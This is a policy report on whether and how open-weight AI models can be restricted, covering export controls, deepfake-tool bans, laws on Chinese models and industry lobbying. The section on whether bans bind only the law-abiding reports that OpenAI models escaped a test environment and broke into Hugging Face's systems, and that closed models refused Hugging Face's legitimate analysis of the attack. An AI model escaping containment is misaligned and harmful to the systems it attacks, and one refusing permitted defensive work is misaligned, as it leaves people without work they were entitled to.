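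### How far the comparison with encryption holds

Model weights are as easy to copy as encryption software, but much harder to produce. Bernstein wrote Snuffle as a student, and any competent programmer with a textbook could have written something similar. The National Research Council noted that people could carry encryption methods across a border in their heads. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that training a leading model in 2026 costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A government could therefore prevent the release of most new frontier weights by persuading a few companies to keep them private, which was never possible with encryption.

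This advantage depends on which companies a government can regulate. The encryption controls had an effect because American companies dominated the software market. Chinese companies now publish most of the strongest open models, so a US rule on publication would not cover them. The advantage also shrinks with time. According to the estimates Woodward and Rogoyski use, better training methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of ability about every eight months. By 2026 a developer could match a 2023 model for less than ten million dollars, down from tens of millions. Controls on publication might keep the newest abilities scarce for a while, but older ones would become affordable to more organisations.

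Large models are also easier to restrict than PGP because they are expensive to run. PGP ran on an ordinary home computer, whereas most users of a model as large as Kimi K3 depend on a host that a government can regulate. States can afford their own hosts. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a national facility for running open or licensed models would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. Smaller models don't need an outside host. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, points to free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio, which run compressed models on consumer hardware, and argues that restrictions without a supervised alternative would push people towards tools that nobody monitors. Some of the evidence for this is indirect. In one survey, 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders suspected or knew that employees were using prohibited AI tools, but breaking workplace rules is much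 less risky than breaking export law.

Weights may also have weaker legal protection than source code. The Ninth Circuit relied on the fact that programmers write source code for other people to read, and nobody can read a model's abilities off its weights in the same way. According to the Internet Library, the dissenting judge thought even source code was mainly a functional tool. The old loophole for printed code would be useless too, because at a thousand numbers to a page, gpt-oss-120b would fill 120 million pages. But the Sixth Circuit held that code doesn't lose its protection merely because it is also functional, and a court could apply the same reasoning to weights that researchers publish for others to study.

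The purpose of the restriction also differs, and on this point the comparison is less encouraging for people who want to restrict open models. US intelligence benefited whenever an ordinary foreign business left its messages unencrypted, so the controls could be useful even though anyone determined to get PGP could do so. Slowing the general adoption of open models might similarly reduce fraud or harassment, but it would do much less to stop a small group trying to make a biological weapon.

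## Have platforms and laws managed to remove open tools for making sexual deepfakes?

Sexual deepfakes are fake images or videos that show a real person naked or in a sexual act. Restricting the tools used to make them can be worthwhile even if it only reduces casual use, as with fraud and harassment. Companies and governments have tried harder to suppress these tools than any other class of open AI tools, so there is some evidence of what enforcement achieves.

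People make sexual deepfakes in two main ways. Some use a version of an open image model, such as Stable Diffusion or Flux, that somebody has fine-tuned on photographs of one person. Others use a "nudify" service, a website or app that turns an ordinary photograph into a fake nude, often by running an open model on the operator's servers. The first method takes some skill, but nudify services require hardly any. Köver (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, describes a service that gives new users their first few images free in return for an email address.

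### What was on the public sites

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, provides the best count of fine-tuned models. It covers every model that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models. There were 34,439 of these models, and users downloaded them 14.9 million times between the site's launch in November 2022 and the end of 2024. Some of the people depicted were not widely known. More than 1,000 of the models carried an Instagram tag, and one depicted a person with fewer than 10,000 followers there.

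About 80% of the models were LoRAs, small add-on files that adjust an open model without changing its original weights. According to descriptions and tutorials the researchers read, someone can make one from as few as 20 photographs in about 15 minutes on a good home computer.

Hawkins and colleagues then labelled 15,349 variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux by hand, leaving out models that few people had downloaded. They used names and descriptions to judge whether each variant was meant to depict a real person. Just over 2,000 were deepfake models, and 96% of those depicted women. Civitai hosted nearly all of them, while Hugging Face hosted only 197.

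These figures measure supply and interest better than they measure abuse. For ethical reasons the researchers generated no images, and nobody knows how many images users made or how many were sexual. Only 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models were tagged "sexy", and far fewer were tagged "nude". But uploaders had a reason to be discreet, because Civitai prohibited sexual depictions of real people. It applied that rule to the pictures on its pages but not to the models themselves, so an uploader could comply by advertising a model with a clothed portrait.

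Civitai enforced some rules much more strictly. The researchers found no models designed to produce photorealistic images of children, and the company had reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child abuse material. It could probably have removed many of the adult models too.

### Civitai's ban

In 2025 payment companies put pressure on Civitai. The site needed to accept cards because it sold memberships and Buzz, a currency users spent on generating images. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reported that Civitai first stopped creators from earning money on content showing real people and made that content harder to find. This did not satisfy its card processor, which dropped the site. Card payments stopped on 23 May, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*.

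The day before, Civitai had announced that it would remove every model and image of a real person, including innocent ones. Its notice, *Policy Update* (2025), said the removal was required to continue talks with specialist payment companies. Civitai also cited new laws in the United States and Europe, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. President Trump had signed one of them, the Take It Down Act, that week. Tensor.Art, a similar site, then "temporarily" restricted pornographic and celebrity models. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* attributes this change to payment companies too.

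The people who made the models had much less money at stake than the site did. By the Oxford count, all the "Celebrity" models together had earned about $1,500 in tips. Cutting off the money put pressure on the site but gave uploaders little reason to stop, and some moved their files elsewhere. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that users re-uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face.

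That is the only available measurement of how many banned models moved elsewhere. As a rough estimate, 5,000 models are about 15% of the 34,439 that the Oxford researchers had counted. The true share was probably lower, because Civitai's collection must have kept growing until the ban. Uploaders had added almost 2,400 such models in December 2024 alone. On this evidence, most of the banned models did not reappear on the most obvious alternative site.

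The share of demand that moved could be much larger than the share of models that did, because downloads were concentrated among popular models. The 100 most popular "Celebrity" models, 0.3% of the total, accounted for nearly 10% of downloads. If users saved the popular models first, 5,000 files could meet most of the demand. The count also leaves out private groups and smaller sites. The number of known deepfake models on Hugging Face rose from 197 to more than 25 times as many, though the two counts used different methods.

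The ban almost certainly made the models harder to find on Civitai, which had offered a searchable catalogue with a tag for celebrities. There seems to be no later count comparable with the Oxford study, and nobody has measured whether the ban reduced the number of sexual images people made.

### Action against nudify services

A nudify service is easier to remove than a file because its operator needs servers, a web address and usually a way to take payment. In August 2024 the San Francisco city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 nudify sites, which had received more than 200 million visits in the first half of that year. By June 2025 ten of them had gone offline or become unavailable in California. One operator, Briver, agreed to pay $100,000 and stop running nudify sites.

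The lawsuit closed particular businesses, but their competitors carried on. In July 2025 Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, examined 85 nudify sites and estimated that together they drew 18.5 million visitors a month. Many relied on Amazon, Google or Cloudflare for hosting or sign-in services. Regulators may achieve more when they also put pressure on the companies that supply these sites. Australia's online safety regulator announced in November 2025 that three widely used nudify services had withdrawn from the country after it took enforcement action. It also said that Hugging Face had tightened its terms for people who share models.

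People have made sexual deepfakes with hosted models as well as open tools. In early 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, generated thousands of nude images of real people, including minors, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026). Because the company hosts Grok, it could block these requests for everyone, and it did so after an international outcry. Until then, such images were easier to produce with Grok than with any downloaded model.

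### Laws against the tools

Most earlier laws on deepfakes covered people who shared the images. Newer ones also cover people who make the images, or who make or supply the tools.

| Law | What it covers | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Take It Down Act | Publishing intimate images without consent, including AI-made ones; platforms must remove them within 48 hours of a valid request | In force; the removal duty has applied since May 2026 |
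| UK offence on fake images of adults | Creating such an image, or asking someone else to | In force since 6 February 2026 |
| UK offence on nudification tools | Making, adapting or supplying them | In force since 29 June 2026 |
| UK offence on child-abuse image generators | Making, adapting, possessing or supplying them | Enacted; officially listed as not in force in August 2026 |
| EU ban under the AI Act | Supplying or using AI systems to make sexual deepfakes or child abuse material | Applies from 2 December 2026 |

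The Take It Down Act doesn't cover tools. A site that hosts only models, with no intimate images, has nothing to remove under it.

The UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* is much more direct. It criminalises making, adapting or supplying a "thing" for use as a generator of fake intimate images, with a maximum sentence of three years. A thing can be a program, a file or an online service, so the offence can cover a LoRA as well as a nudify site. The test is whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the defendant had made or supplied it for that use. Defendants can avoid conviction by proving they took all reasonable steps to prevent its use on people who hadn't consented.

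Sites that only store users' files are exempt if they didn't know what a file was and remove it promptly once they do. A specific complaint would therefore matter a great deal for a site like Hugging Face. Prosecution would be harder if the uploader advertised a model with clothed portraits, because the prosecutor would have to show from the circumstances that the model was meant for intimate images. British citizens and companies can also commit the offence abroad, but a foreign operator with no assets or staff in Britain faces little risk.

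Keeping a nudification tool on one's own computer isn't covered, although using it to make an image of an adult without consent has been a crime since February under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026*. For tools that make images of child abuse, the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* also covers possession, with a maximum sentence of five years. The images themselves were already illegal to make, possess or distribute, as the law firm Osborne Clarke notes in *Online Safety*. The new offence would let prosecutors charge someone who has such a model on a seized laptop even if police find no images. This is a rare attempt to regulate private copies of an AI model, but it doesn't make those copies easier to find.

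There is little evidence of enforcement because the rules are new. The Home Office published its police guidance, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), only on 15 October, three and a half months after the offence on nudification tools came into force.

As of 5 December, the EU ban on nudification apps had been in force only since 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Companies that break it face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, according to Faisal's *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2* (2026). National authorities are responsible for enforcing the ban, but in late November 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for doing so, The Brussels Times reported.

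The EU ban also applies to companies that don't sell nudify apps. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) reports that providers may not put an AI system on the EU market without adequate technical safeguards against such material, and gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples. The company behind a hosted system like Grok can maintain both, but publishers of open models can't. What the law can require of those publishers is a wider question about general-purpose models.

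### Why these bans met little opposition from developers

AI developers mounted no campaign against the bans on nudification tools comparable to their July 2026 letter defending open-weight models. Meta and Google supported the Take It Down Act, which the US Senate passed unanimously and the House passed by 409 votes to 2. Civil liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation objected, mainly because they feared that platforms would delete lawful images to meet the 48-hour deadline. In Britain, the Labour government introduced its ban partly in response to an amendment from Baroness Bertin, a Conservative (Hanson and Levitt, 2026, *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies*).

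One reason is that few respectable businesses depend on these tools, while many have been embarrassed by them. Meta had sued a Hong Kong company in June 2025 for advertising nudify apps on Facebook and Instagram. Another reason is that the UK offence does not cover the underlying models. In the Oxford sample, deepfake models accounted for 8.5% of the downloads of Stable Diffusion variants on Civitai and 21% of those of Flux variants. On Hugging Face the figures were 0.05% and 3.3%. Removing every deepfake version would therefore hardly affect most people who used these models, whereas a ban on Stable Diffusion itself would have affected all of them.

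Opposition came mostly from the people who uploaded and used the deepfake models, and they had little need to lobby because they could copy the files to another site. Pressure from payment companies probably reduced casual access the most, because it closed the largest catalogue to everyone at once, while the lawsuits mainly sent customers to other services. Neither affected the base models, so anyone willing to spend the time can still make a new LoRA from 20 photographs of a person. Lawmakers could close that gap only by restricting the general models as well, which would bring opposition from developers who did not object to the narrower bans.

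## Which laws could restrict open-weight models, and whom would they bind?

To restrict a general-purpose model, lawmakers could target its developer, the companies that host it, the businesses that use it, or the private individuals who download it anonymously. It would be hard to reach all of them with one law, especially if the developer is abroad. The table lists the main US options and one that only China has.

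| Instrument | Whom it could bind | Whom it would miss | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export licence for publishing weights | US developers | Most foreign developers; anyone who already has a copy | Published software is exempt |
| Entity List | Companies that supply a listed developer | People who download its models | The Chinese developer Zhipu is listed |
| Supply-chain rules on foreign technology | US hosts and business users | Hosts abroad; private downloaders | Proposed for Chinese models |
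| Liability for hosts | Download sites and cloud companies | Hosts abroad; private copies | Proposed for general-purpose models |
| Procurement and device bans | Government agencies and their suppliers | Everyone else | Some governments have banned DeepSeek's app from official devices |
| Chinese export limits | Chinese developers | Developers elsewhere; existing copies | Reportedly under consideration in July |

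### The exemption for published software

US export rules already cover software and technology as well as goods, but eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* exempts most unclassified software and technology once they are available to the public without restrictions on passing them on. Posting a file on a public website is enough. Meta might need a licence to email controlled, unpublished weights to a company in Shanghai, but it could post the same weights on Hugging Face without one, and the company could download them there.

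The Commerce Department could narrow this exemption. It already controls some published encryption software and files posted online for 3D-printing guns. A similar exception for powerful model weights would require American developers to get a licence before publishing them.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security introduced an export control specifically for model weights. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, added entry 4E091 to the control list, covering the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ computational operations. Exporting these weights to any country would require a licence, with some exceptions for trusted companies. Officials would normally approve applications for 18 allied destinations and refuse the rest.

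Published weights were exempt, no matter how much computing power the developer had used. The bureau knew of no open model above the threshold and judged the best open models weaker than the best closed ones. It also thought the benefits of open release outweighed the risks "for now", citing small companies that build translation software and independent researchers who study safety.

A second exemption covered closed models that were no more capable than the best open one. Let N be the number of operations needed to train a model as capable as the best open model. The threshold for closed models was then:

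licence threshold = 10²⁶ or N, whichever is higher

If a Chinese company published a model that would take 3 × 10²⁶ operations to match, an American company could export a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations without a licence. People who fine-tuned open models and kept the results private could add 2 × 10²⁵ operations or a quarter of N, whichever was higher, before losing the exemption for published weights. N is 3 × 10²⁶ in this example, so they could add 7.5 × 10²⁵.

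The bureau reasoned that nobody has a reason to steal a closed model if a better one is free. This limits the case for controlling closed models as well as open ones, because a government gains little from guarding weights that open models have already matched. A foreign company can decide when to release an open model that matches them.

The rule also covered closed models trained abroad on chips or servers subject to US export rules. A Chinese developer might therefore have needed a US licence to send private weights to a foreign customer, but not to publish them. The rule placed no new restrictions on using a model over the internet.

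Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it, but left the text in the regulations. The rule was still legally in effect a year later, according to a decision by Congress's watchdog, GAO (*U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*, 2026). The law firm Pillsbury advised exporters to keep checking their transactions against it, partly because the government has five years to pursue violations. Commerce formally repealed the rule in November 2026, according to Gayed's *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026), so its control on closed weights remained in law for 18 months without being enforced.

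The exemption for open models followed July 2024 advice from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), another Commerce agency, to monitor these models instead of restricting them. NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the part of its report that compares the options, accepts that restrictions might keep dangerous biological models from some users. But it warns that restrictions could hinder safety research and drive talent abroad, and that the risks would remain if other countries did not restrict their own models.

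The Trump administration moved from monitoring open models towards promoting American ones. Its July 2025 AI Action Plan called for exporting the country's "full AI technology stack", including models, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). Some monitoring continued, and by August 2026 the Commerce Department's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had published five reports on Chinese open-weight models.

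### Rules aimed at Chinese developers

Export rules are poorly suited to restricting Chinese models because they control what leaves the United States, and these models are coming in. In July 2026, officials floated an idea that Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* mocks as "imposing export controls on imports".

Another option was the Entity List. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that month that listings were "on the table". A listing may make it harder for a developer to train its next model, but it doesn't forbid Americans to download models the developer has already published. Zhipu, now known as Z.ai, was on the list when it released GLM 5.2, one of the leading open models of 2026. The coding platforms Cursor and Windsurf have built Zhipu models into their products.

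The president could go further by declaring a national emergency and restricting commercial dealings with Chinese developers. Such an order might not cover a free download from a third party's website. In the Tornado Cash case, a court held that a similar order could not cover code that nobody controls, because such code isn't property. Large companies that host the models would be easier to restrict. For example, Kimi K3's licence requires any company that sells access to models and has revenue above $20 million a year to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot, the model's developer. The government could forbid American companies to sign.

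The Just Security article recommends that companies accusing Chinese developers of copying their models go to the International Trade Commission, which can block imports that infringe American intellectual property. That may not work for model weights, because a federal appeals court held in 2015 that the commission's authority covers physical articles, not files sent over the internet.

Commerce's supply-chain programme is a better fit, since it covers foreign technology that Americans buy or use. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* suggests using it to bar American companies from hosting Chinese models or sending data to Chinese services. Commerce could name individual developers, as in its June 2024 ban on the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky, or cover a whole category of products, as it did in January 2025 for internet-connected cars with Chinese or Russian technology.

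Neither precedent matches a downloaded model exactly. Kaspersky's software had privileged access to customers' computers, and Russian law could compel the company to help the intelligence services, whereas weights running on an American server send nothing to Beijing. The article points to other dangers, citing a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe flaws when prompts mentioned topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. The Commerce Department would also have to decide whether a version of Kimi K3 fine-tuned by an American company was still a Chinese model.

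According to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*, the White House preferred bans on particular models to a general one.

### Hosts and government users

Congress has targeted a foreign product before by making its hosts liable. Under its 2024 law on TikTok, app stores and hosting companies faced fines of up to $5,000 per user if they kept distributing the app while a Chinese company controlled it. The law did not penalize the users themselves. The Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025, but President Trump then repeatedly postponed enforcement.

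A similar law for AI could require Hugging Face to take down a model, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft to stop running it. Hosts could fairly easily follow an order that named particular models. A general duty to exclude dangerous models would be harder to follow, because hosts often don't know what a model can do. According to its documentation, Microsoft has not evaluated the models it doesn't sell directly, which include Chinese open-weight models, and leaves that job to customers.

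Governments have the most freedom to restrict AI on their own computers. Australia and Texas banned DeepSeek's app from government devices in early 2025. Such bans mainly address the data that the app sends to China. A broader procurement rule could cover model weights that an agency or contractor runs itself. In 2026, US officials suggested banning Chinese models from government systems.

Such rules can spread beyond government. The Just Security article on testing cites a federal security standard that began as guidance and is now a condition of defence contracts. If model-testing standards also became a contract condition, a software company that sells to both the Pentagon and private customers might find it simplest to drop an untested model everywhere.

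Lawfare reports that seven senators who wanted the Commerce Department to scrutinise Chinese models cited the multibillion-dollar programme to remove Huawei's telecoms equipment. Models could be harder to find than Huawei antennas on masts, because an agency may not know which model a supplier has built into its software.

### Would a publication ban violate free speech?

American developers would probably challenge a ban on publishing weights in court. Several groups told NTIA in 2024 that the First Amendment protects weights as it does source code. The Abundance Institute, a think tank, argued that people have a protected interest in publishing weights because weights communicate information to a computer. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor and co-author of *Untangling AI Openness*, argued in 2024 that there is no general right to distribute weights. The encryption cases of the 1990s didn't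 settle the question, even for source code.

The First Amendment objection is strongest against a law that requires developers to obtain a licence before publishing, which resembles the system that the Ninth Circuit called a prior restraint in 1999. It is weakest against a procurement rule, which doesn't restrict publication. A ban on hosting foreign models falls between the two. The TikTok ruling gives the government only limited support for such a ban, because the Supreme Court relied on the risk that China would collect Americans' data, and that risk doesn't arise when an American company runs the weights itself.

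The government would also weaken its case by banning a model for the political views in its answers. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* complains, among other things, that Chinese models repeat party positions on Tiananmen Square and territorial disputes. A court would probably look much more favourably on a ban based on a model's measured abilities in hacking or biology.

### What China could do

The Chinese government could stop Moonshot or DeepSeek from publishing weights, which US law can't do directly. Uren mentioned reports in July 2026 that Beijing was considering export restrictions on new open-weight models. Releases had continued as of the following month, when Stanford researcher Graham Webster argued in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance the commercial and diplomatic benefits of open release against the security risks.

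Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will prompt a ban, because China already monitors its internet closely and the best models need expensive hardware. A serious cyberattack on Chinese interests, or proof that a model can help make a pathogen, seems more likely to prompt one. Even then, Beijing could require developers to filter their training data instead of keeping the weights private. It may also feel that it can wait, since new dangers should appear first in the United States, whose leading models are roughly six months ahead of Chinese open ones.

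Chinese companies might also stop publishing weights for business reasons. Alibaba kept its strongest Qwen 3.6 model closed in 2026, probably to sell access through its own cloud, but published weights again with Qwen 3.8. A Chinese ban would cut the supply of new open models far more than any US rule on publication. But Beijing would base a ban on the risks to China, and might tolerate a model that mainly endangered other countries.

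### Do bans bind only the law-abiding?

Critics of a US ban often object that it would restrict only people who obey the law. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng, who expects that American companies would lose access while bad actors abroad "would simply download" the weights.

A ban on Chinese models could deprive lawful users of useful tools. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped the company's test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with closed frontier models, the models' safeguards blocked the work because it looked like hacking. Hugging Face then ran GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines and analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job it said would usually take days. A ban would have denied Hugging Face this model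 without preventing the attack, which came from OpenAI's models.

Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, replies that people make the same objection to gun control, and that gun laws improve public safety without perfect compliance. Governments also ban copyright infringement and child abuse images, although some people break those laws. Most people get a model from a site like Hugging Face or use it through a cloud company, and US law can reach both. After a ban, they would have to look in places that ordinary companies avoid. MacCarthy accepts that hosts and users abroad leave a real gap in enforcement, and he wants the United States to negotiate with China to close it.

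The comparison with guns is only partly convincing. Seizing a gun removes it from circulation, and smugglers have to bring in each gun separately, but one person with a copy of Kimi K3 can supply everyone else. Child abuse images are a closer comparison because they are just as easy to copy, and governments combat them with possession offences, duties on hosts and international policing. But a ban on those images doesn't harm lawful users, whereas many businesses have come to rely on Chinese open models.

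MacCarthy's argument is strongest for large models and for harms that depend on the number of people involved. A fraudster with a laptop can't run Kimi K3 without a host. If American hosts drop the model, some fraudsters will find a foreign host and others will settle for a weaker model, so total fraud may fall.

Peng's objection is stronger when the model is small, when copies have already spread, or when the people a ban most needs to stop are abroad or highly motivated. A ban on downloads mostly stops people who give up easily, and they were the least likely to succeed anyway. If it stopped nine out of ten groups that wanted to make a biological weapon, the risk would therefore fall by less than 90%.

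How much a ban would harm companies also depends on what remains legal. They could give up one dangerous model fairly easily if they had another of similar quality and price. In mid-2026, a ban on all Chinese open models would have harmed them much more, because most of the strongest alternatives were closed and more expensive.

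## Why do developers oppose restrictions, and does their opposition change policy?

People who oppose restrictions on open models want different things. A startup that uses Kimi K3 because it is cheap would probably accept an American model at the same price, but a researcher who studies how Chinese models behave would not.

### Who objects, and why

Cost matters most to businesses that send a model large numbers of routine requests. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported on their investigation of three such companies: Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding platform Cursor. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the companies used Chinese open-weight models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. The committees' chairmen want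 American companies to stop relying on these models but accept that the models are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the leading American ones.

Other users care more about control. A hospital that runs a model on its own machines doesn't have to send patient records to anyone. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) adds that a car or a rescue drone needs to respond without waiting for a distant server and keep working when its connection fails. These are reasons to have an open model, though not necessarily a Chinese one.

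Researchers need to alter models as well as use them. To test how easily safeguards can be removed, for example, Hossain and colleagues needed the weights of the models they attacked. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser in the Biden White House, said that losing access to all the Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research", according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*.

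Many companies also fear depending on a few suppliers, and those outside the United States fear that Washington will cut them off. After the June 2026 order against Anthropic, the policy analyst Saif Khan expected much of the world to lean towards Chinese open-weight models, according to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026). The House chairmen worry about dependence on China, citing stricter licence terms, like Kimi K3's, and reports that Beijing might limit access from abroad. If it did, companies could keep running the copies they already had but might not get the next version.

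The free-speech objection, which the Abundance Institute (2024) put to NTIA, doesn't depend on how useful a model is, so it would apply to a licensing system even if every model had a good substitute. The industry letter of July 2026 doesn't mention free speech.

Many of the companies that signed the letter also make money from open models. Nvidia sells the chips that run them, and in March 2026 it announced plans to spend $26 billion over five years to develop open-weight models, according to the Chinese business report *25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默？* (吕, 2026). Microsoft and Google sell access to open models through their cloud services. Meta's free models put pressure on its closed rivals' prices. The investment firms Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator back startups that cannot afford to train a large model themselves.

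### California's SB 1047

Several of the same companies had already fought a restriction in California. In 2024 the state legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener covering models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, hire outside auditors every year and be able to shut down a model. They would also have had to take reasonable care to avoid creating an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass deaths or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage.

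The final bill applied the shutdown duty only to copies that the developer controlled, so it threatened open models less than many people assumed. The duty of care was a bigger problem because it made the original developer responsible for modified versions, including those that someone else had fine-tuned for less than $10 million. Removing a model's refusals costs far less than that, so Meta might have had to answer for a future version of Llama that a stranger had altered.

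Meta, Google, OpenAI, Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator opposed the bill. Anthropic, which had asked for amendments and got many of them, said its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing that it regulated models based on their size and cost instead of how people used them, and so might miss small but dangerous ones. He also worried about holding back innovation. The companies' lobbying may have influenced his decision, but it is hard to tell how much.

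A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower bill by the same senator. It requires large frontier developers to publish and follow safety plans, report serious incidents to the state, and protect employees who raise concerns. It leaves out the earlier bill's shutdown duty, yearly audits, ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, and responsibility for other people's modifications. SB 53 does not itself prevent a developer from publishing a model's weights.

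California therefore regulated frontier developers but left out the provisions that would have made open release most difficult. It could have enforced those provisions against Meta, which is based there.

### The dispute over Chinese models

According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI*, the Trump administration considered four measures against Chinese models in 2025: a trade blacklisting of several developers, an official warning about their models, an order making American hosts liable for security breaches, and new supply-chain rules. Officials who worried about stifling innovation stopped all four, long before the industry published its letter. TechRadar reports that the White House also held back from blacklisting DeepSeek to avoid raising tensions with China.

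Some officials who had resisted restrictions had left by the summer of 2026. On 16 July, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which matched leading American models in several areas and cost much less to use. Michael Kratsios, the president's chief technology adviser, accused Moonshot of covertly training it on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable model. A Moonshot executive denied this and credited the company's own work on the model's architecture. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and blacklisting for companies that copied American models this way.

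The administration mainly complained about theft, and the evidence that K3 was dangerous was weaker. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* reports that British and American government testers found K3's hacking abilities significantly below those of other frontier models. Kratsios also defended open development and said ordinary distillation played a vital role in it.

On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations published a letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. They asked the government to avoid "premature restrictions" and to help startups and researchers get computing power. Within about a day, Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) counted 32 signatories, including OpenAI, which was not one of the original 25. PPC Land counted 77 a few days later, and by 3 August there were more than 270. Nvidia's chief executive,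 Jensen Huang, promoted the letter in his first post on X, which was viewed 63 million times.

The companies also lobbied in private. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* summarises a New York Times report based on interviews with more than half a dozen current and former government and industry officials. Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, had spent weeks debating whether to intervene. Their options included sanctions, a trade blacklist, and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers. Executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta argued for open models in messages and calls. The administration then backed off and turned to making American models more competitive. In August it also left open models out of its voluntary testing scheme.

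This sequence suggests that the lobbying worked, but other factors also favoured the companies. Xi Jinping was due to visit in September, and people in the industry didn't expect harsh measures before then. Some officials already sympathised with the companies' position. Kyle Chan of Brookings said the administration seemed "more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). It is impossible to say whether the administration would have gone ahead without the letter.

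The government still pursued narrower measures after the retreat. In September, Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). That month the National Security Agency, which had considered a warning about Chinese developers in 2025, issued a joint advisory with two other agencies, and the House committees used it in their investigation. The committees' November report recommends keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. By then there was more evidence of danger, and the chairmen cited a new model from the Chinese developer Zhipu that an American company had found could build complete cyberattacks by itself.

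The Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade group for companies that sell software to businesses, continued the industry's lobbying on 2 December by urging lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). The group had set out its position in August in *Supporting Choice in the AI Model Ecosystem* (BSA, 2026). It wants federal agencies to judge products on performance and security, and rules to depend on how an organisation uses a model, regardless of how the developer released it. Excluding Chinese models from federal contracts would conflict with the first request.

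### Were OpenAI and Anthropic trying to remove competitors?

David Sacks, an outside White House adviser on AI, wrote in July that the leading closed labs "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". Sacks has long warned of regulatory capture, in which companies help shape rules that protect them from rivals.

OpenAI and Anthropic had a motive to seek restrictions, since both were preparing to sell shares to the public and cheap Chinese models were putting pressure on their prices. The New York Times reported that both were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese models. One person close to the administration told Axios that leading labs "or their allies" proposed a ban on open models every three to five months. That source was anonymous and didn't name the labs, so this is weak evidence against either company.

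Dario Amodei replied for Anthropic on 27 July that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called open models without dangerous abilities a public good. He thinks the main danger is that an authoritarian government will build a more powerful model than any American one and use it for military dominance or repression. Such a government could keep its model secret, so stopping American businesses from using published weights would do nothing to prevent this.

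Anthropic asked for three other measures. The first was to stop selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China and crack down on smuggling. The second was to act against large-scale distillation of American models. The third was to require safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release.

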